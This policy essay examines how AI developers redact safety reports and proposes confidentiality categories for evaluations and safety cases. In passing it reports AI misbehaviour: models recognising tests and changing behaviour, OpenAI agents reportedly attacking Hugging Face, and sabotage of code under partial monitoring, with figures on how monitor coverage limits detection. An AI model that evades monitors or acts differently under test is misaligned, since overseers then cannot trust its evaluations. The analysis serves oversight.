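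Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites Politico. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major incidents to Commerce. Registered outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and tell Commerce of certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act divides public reports from government filings in broadly the same way.

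The two proposals differ more in who could adjust the rules later. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post on the blog thezvi, describes the draft as stronger on transparency than the FRONTIER Act but weaker on enforcement. It also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thought the draft gave auditors better access to information but included almost no power to make regulations. If he is right, Commerce could do little to redefine what developers may redact as tests change, so Congress would have to get the categories right at the start. Bullock also saw a reason to limit such powers, since an administration could use them against a company it disliked. Redaction rules carry some of that risk, because an official could demand unusually detailed justifications from one developer. Applying the rules equally to all developers, and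 making them only after public consultation, would reduce it.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. He defended common federal standards for public disclosure of testing and for incident reporting, but promised to revise the provisions that would override state laws, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. A single standard would spare developers from preparing different redactions for different states. It would also remove the check that a more open state provides when the federal rule allows too much secrecy.

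Two other proposals are at an earlier stage. Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. A monitor working inside a company would see drafts, internal messages and failed tests that no developer would put in a formal report. Confidentiality rules would then have to cover what the monitor may write down and pass on, as well as what the company files. In the House, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. Much will depend on the exact text of both proposals, as the disputed words in the FRONTIER Act show.

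### Auditors under the White House agreement

While Congress debates compulsory audits, the administration has asked companies to accept them voluntarily. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an agreement that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Schiff responded in October that profit and competition make such voluntary safeguards insufficient, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

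Like California's records law, FOIA gives the public no right to an audit report that stays with the auditor and the company. If companies sent their reports to the government, the administration could make a large difference by stating, before the first ones arrive, that it will publish each audit's scope, conclusions and recommended corrections. Companies could still refuse to send their reports because the agreement is unenforceable. The FRONTIER Act's proposed audits would not depend on companies' consent, and the public would at least get a summary and a redacted copy.

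## Sorting a frontier model's evaluation report and safety case into categories

California's law, the EU's code and the proposed FRONTIER Act all let developers choose which passages to remove from a public safety document. To replace that choice with fixed categories, a regulator would need to know what developers withhold now and how much readers lose as a result.

### What developers leave out

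In early 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by hiding flaws in code. The report is close to a safety case. Anthropic redacted five passages and gave the full text to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judges the redactions on their scope, the reasons Anthropic gave, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the redacted text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

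Anthropic attributed four redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought that publishing the five passages would do Anthropic some harm and give the public little information about the risk. But it found that one of the "intellectual property" passages contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little harm to itself. The wrong label did no harm here, but in a category scheme the reason for a redaction can determine when secrecy ends, so a mislabelled passage could be released too early or too late.

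Readers missed more through omissions than through the five redactions. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR. It told METR, for example, that a test of the model's ability to carry out a hidden task had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR did not review whether such answers belonged in the report.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) gives a clearer example. To show that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, which concerned replacing an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions privately. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so every employee could have thought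 the chance was 40%. One of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because it had other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months in public use. Publishing the answer options would hardly have helped a competitor or an attacker, and without them readers could not tell how weak the survey evidence was.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, included a review written by its own model Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the review called the report mostly candid but criticised it for leaving out the most informative incident. Anthropic agreed the criticism was fair and published it. A company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, but this review alerted readers to an omission that redaction marks would not have revealed.

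In its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could cause severe harm only if it had both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed review by outside experts in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised the safety case's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to release the tests. But DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition. It also had not explained whether "internal deployment" meant use by its own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or how long the safety case would remain valid. The reviewers also lacked the supporting hazard analyses, if DeepMind had written any.

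Because DeepMind had published the steps of its argument, the reviewers could still find a serious weakness in it without any secret test data. They pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed about 8.5 million computers without anyone acting stealthily. A model with similar access might therefore cause severe harm without exceptional stealth.

### Who controls an evaluator's report

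In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI made a similar promise. Reuters reported in October that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take trade secrets to rivals. Both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic appeared to have changed its position in some of the talks.

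Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek the right to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

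Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Arguments about what is confidential may then come after the tests, when the developer knows which results are embarrassing. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. A category scheme would settle how to treat each kind of information before anyone knew the results, though the overlap would remain.

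The evidence that is most informative about risk can overlap heavily with information that could help other developers. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, carries a German version of METR's summary. METR could publish its overall conclusions about the risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

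METR had reached a better result earlier in the year, when it assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) begins with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers know whether the missing material matters without revealing a developer's secrets.

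### Proposals for models used inside companies

Two proposals from 2026 come closer to a category scheme. Both concern models that developers use internally, sometimes long before releasing them.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) offers a reporting standard meant to satisfy the California and New York laws and the EU code. A developer would discuss whether a model or an employee has the ability, inclination and opportunity to cause serious harm. The evidence about models is suitable for a public summary. The evidence about disloyal employees would go to the regulator in a separate confidential annex, because details of staff vetting and monitoring could help someone evade them. The developer would also have to explain why it had omitted any listed kind of evidence, so that readers could tell a deliberate omission from a gap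 in the assessment. It would update the report within 14 days of a change that invalidated the safety case, and at least every three months.

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list 15 items under four headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. In general, they would have developers publish a summary and give the details to regulators and trusted evaluators. Developers would delay publishing how an internal model relates to their released models, because this could reveal their plans, and would give figures on computing power in a form that hides the exact amounts. The paper also distinguishes training that shapes a model's behaviour, which developers can usually describe safely, from safeguards that catch violations, whose details could expose weaknesses.

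Both papers would give the regulator a much fuller copy than the public, but neither includes a rule for settling disputes over particular passages. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to decide what to publish until the risks of disclosure are clearer. They also accept that outsiders cannot easily verify a report without access to the models and the systems around them. The proposals are therefore more useful as a list of what a scheme should cover than as a finished scheme.

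### An evaluation report in twelve parts

The table below is the author's illustration of how a regulator might sort an evaluation report, not an existing rule. It assumes the regulator can demand the whole report and that a statute exempts the confidential parts from public records requests. The fourth column gives the default for a passage whose sensitivity is unclear.

| Component | Status | Reason | Default if unclear | Review trigger |
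|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and test dates | Public; code name for an unreleased model | Readers need to know which model the results concern | Public | Release, or 90 days |
| Risk threshold | Public | The results mean little without it | Public | Any change to the threshold |
| Headline result and margin of error | Public | It is the main finding | Public | A correction or new test |
| Results for individual tasks | Public in broad bands; exact scores to the regulator | Exact scores may show an attacker where the model is most useful | Bands only | Next major version |
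| Test items | Regulator only | Developers could train models on published items | Regulator only | Retirement of the test |
| Elicitation method | Public summary; details to the regulator | Readers need to know how hard the testers tried | Public summary | 12 months |
| Hazardous biological detail | Officials inspect it without keeping a copy | It could help someone cause mass harm | Inspection only | Yearly expert review, with no automatic release |
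| Safeguard design | Type and measured performance public; settings to the regulator | Settings could help someone evade the safeguard | Settings withheld | Replacement of the safeguard |
| Unrepaired weakness | Existence, severity and repair date public; method to the regulator | Users need a warning, but the method could enable an attack | Method withheld | Repair, or 90 days |
| Training method and computing power | Regulator only, with a public range if a conclusion depends on it | Competitors could copy the method | Regulator only | 12 months |
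| Reviewers' identities | Organisation public; individual names only with consent | Privacy and personal safety | Names withheld | Consent, or a new threat |
| Reviewer dissent | Public, without dangerous details | Readers need to know where experts disagree | Public | Release of the underlying details |

Elicitation means testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability, perhaps by giving it better tools, more attempts or extra training. A low score after weak elicitation is poor evidence that a model is safe. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence on whether Opus 4.6 could hide its reasoning, partly because the tests did not use strong elicitation. The public summary therefore has to state which kinds of tools and training the testers used and how many attempts they allowed, even if the exact instructions stay confidential.

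Biological detail gets the strictest treatment, because a leak from the regulator could do as much harm as publication. Officials would inspect it on the developer's system, much as EPA's Inputs Verification Tool checks figures that the agency never collects. The developer would have to keep an unaltered copy for later review.

Dissent is public by default because a developer has a motive to remove it, and because a reviewer can usually state an objection, such as that the tasks were too easy, without revealing dangerous details. If the objection concerns a specific laboratory step, the reviewer can write in the public version that they think the test left out an important step.

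### A small safety case

In the author's second example, a developer wants to let a new model write code inside the company for three months. The developer claims that the model is very unlikely to damage important systems without anyone noticing. It argues that monitoring software reviews the model's work and catches nearly all harmful changes. In a test, the developer instructed the model to hide harmful changes, and the software caught 95 out of 100.

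| Part of the safety case | Status and reason | Default if unclear | Review trigger | If readers cannot see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim, permitted use and definition of serious damage | Public, because they state what the developer has to prove | Public | Any change of use | They cannot check the conclusion |
| Share of harmful changes caught | Public, because it is the main result | Public | New test or model version | They cannot check the conclusion |
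| Effort to make the model evade the monitor | Public summary, because exact instructions could help an attacker | Public summary | A stronger method | They cannot check the conclusion, since a weak attempt is easy to catch |
| Share of coding sessions reviewed | Public range, because exact figures could reveal gaps | Public range | Any fall in coverage | They cannot check the conclusion |
| Monitor's settings | Regulator only, because they could help someone evade it | Regulator only | Replacement of the monitor | They can check it if the test was realistic |
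| Names of the testers | Withheld for privacy | Withheld | Consent | They can still check it |
| Events that would end the safety case | Public, because the argument has a limited life | Public | One of the events | They cannot tell whether the conclusion still holds |

The chance of catching a harmful change depends on the share of sessions the monitor reviews. If the model cannot tell which sessions those are, and the test was realistic, the chance is that share multiplied by the share of harmful changes caught. This gives 95% if the monitor reviews every session and 9.5% if it reviews a tenth of them. The lower figure is plausible, since METR recommended in March 2026 that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%.

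If the developer withholds the coverage figure, readers know only that the chance is between zero and 95%, so they can't check the conclusion. But they don't need the exact figure. If the developer states that coverage exceeds 90%, readers can work out that the chance is above 85%.

Officials could test other withheld items the same way, by replacing each with its least favourable plausible value and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the developer would have to publish the item, a range or a summary, or get an independent reviewer to confirm it. This method is more precise than the EU food law's test of relevance to safety, but it still requires judgement about what is plausible, and some arguments are too informal for it. It would have worked well for the employee survey, where the least favourable reading of "unlikely" was a chance just under 50%, which does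 not support a claim of very low risk.

An independent reviewer's confirmation is a weaker substitute for the evidence, because readers relying on the reviewer's judgement cannot find mistakes that the reviewer missed.

### New evidence and changing sensitivity

Developers often produce kinds of evidence that earlier reports did not contain. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's finding that its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. A scheme written before anyone measured this would have no category for it. In the twelve-part table, how often the model recognises tests belongs with the headline result, because it affects how far readers can trust the score. The clues that let a model recognise a test belong with the test items, since a future model might learn them from a published report. Delaney and colleagues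 similarly advise developers to consider whether a misbehaving AI system could access what they report.

A confidentiality scheme cannot sort evidence that a developer never thought to include. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report, so better confidentiality rules would not have revealed the problem.

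Disclosing the same incident while the filters were off could have invited misuse, but Anthropic could safely disclose it as soon as the fault was fixed. It did so in August, adding that it had searched the conversations and found no clear malicious use. If the fix had triggered a confidentiality review, a regulator could have asked for a short public notice in the spring and allowed the company more time for the search.

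Material that becomes more sensitive over time is harder to manage, because a regulator cannot undo publication. A description of why a model failed at a dangerous task may be useless to a beginner today, but a later model might supply the missing step. As with the nuclear documents, facts that are harmless separately can become dangerous together. A regulator could require developers to report when a new model makes older public material more dangerous, then stop publishing similar details. For biological material, it would be safer to decide what to keep confidential based on what someone could do with it and a substantially better model, although this would keep some harmless passages secret.

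### Mixed passages and strategic drafting

The table separates components that engineers often describe together. A developer might write that "the model broke into 14 of 20 test systems after we gave it a password-finding tool, but one reviewer thought the systems were too weak". That sentence includes a result, an elicitation method and a dissent. If the exact tool were sensitive, the public version could call it "a specialised tool" and leave the rest unchanged. This preserves more meaning than deleting the sentence, but officials would have to compare the two versions. A form with separate fields would avoid much of that work.

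Transcripts of a model's reasoning are harder to categorize, because a long one can mix harmless remarks with test items and dangerous instructions. Sato wrote that the redactions in METR's public report on GPT-5 included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. A scheme could send full transcripts to the regulator and require a short public extract or description of any transcript that a conclusion relies on.

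Developers could also exploit the headings, for example by describing a failed test under "safeguard design" and claiming that the whole section is confidential. The scheme should therefore classify each passage by its content, whatever heading it appears under. The public version should list every test the developer ran, including those with confidential results, and link each conclusion to its evidence. Officials could then compare the list with the full report.

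This would not catch a developer that left a test out of both versions. Finding such omissions requires access to the original records. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Reuters reported that the two nonprofits received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

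### Forty-six weeks and seven weeks

EPA took 46 weeks to turn its 2010 proposal on greenhouse gas data into its 2011 rule. Models that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, have held first place for a median of seven weeks. If every lead lasted that long, the leading model would change six times during a rulemaking as long as EPA's.

The comparison suggests that a regulator should avoid writing a new rule for each model, but it doesn't show that categories become obsolete every seven weeks. A new leading model may score higher on the same tests, and its report may still fit the existing categories. The model may also come from a different company, so the figure doesn't show how often any one developer files a new report. The index measures ability, not how sensitive a report is or whether it contains a new kind of evidence.

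EPA's 46 weeks are also an imperfect guide to how long an AI rule would take. An AI regulator might need less time because it might start with only a dozen headings and far fewer companies. But it might need more, because EPA could list nearly all its fields in advance and the 46 weeks exclude the time EPA spent preparing the proposal. A more useful measure would be the share of each new report that fits no existing heading. If that share stayed small over several generations of models, the categories could last for years.

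### Remedies for rapid change

Broad functional categories would probably help most. A rule that protects "information that would help someone evade a working safeguard" can cover techniques nobody has invented yet, whereas a list of current techniques would soon be out of date. Broad categories would give officials and developers more to argue about, but a regulator could reduce the disputes by publishing examples and updating them often, as the NRC does with its table for nuclear plants. The regulator would still need a proper consultation before using an example to create a new confidential category, or it could repeat NHTSA's mistake with the early warning data.

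Automatic expiry of confidentiality suits commercial secrets better than dangerous information. After 12 months, competitors may have discovered a testing method, and a company that still needs secrecy can apply to renew it. Automatically publishing biological details could cause serious harm if an official missed a review deadline. Those details should stay confidential until someone reviews them, and the regulator should publish a list of overdue reviews. Otherwise, a yearly review could become as meaningless as the NRC's promise to check fire protection documents only when somebody asked.

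A regulator could give provisional status to evidence that fits no category. It would receive the full material immediately, while the public saw a one-line description. The regulator would have 30 days to choose a status and publish its reasons. If it missed the deadline, commercial information would become public, but anything with a plausible use in an attack would remain confidential. Developers would have an incentive to claim that ordinary results fit no category, since this would gain them a month's secrecy, so the regulator should be able to reject the claim immediately. Thirty days is a short time to assess an unfamiliar biological risk, and a regulator without its own experts would tend to leave such items confidential.

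These remedies all depend on someone checking that developers apply the categories honestly. METR's four criteria are a practical starting point, especially whether the hidden text affects a disputed conclusion. An independent reviewer could examine every redaction that a conclusion depends on and a random sample of the rest, then say publicly whether the missing material matters.

The time this takes depends on the scope of the review. METR produced both versions of its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report within three weeks of receiving the draft. METR's list of publications dates its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report to 20 October and 5 November, about ten and twelve weeks after the report. Barrett and colleagues' six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months on a single safety case. Checking redactions alone should be quicker than assessing the whole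 argument, so a regulator could require that check first and the fuller review later.

Independence is a bigger problem than time. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February reports, the company could redact sensitive information and veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR wants to limit such control to redactions in future. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators had influenced their drafting and redactions. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission for its next investigation has a reason to accept a doubtful redaction in the current one.

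The check may also not happen if the developer is left to commission it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when the report appeared. METR later reviewed two sections. A regulator could make the check more dependable by choosing the reviewer itself, paying the reviewer from a fee on all developers, and giving the reviewer the right to publish its statement on redactions without the developer's consent.
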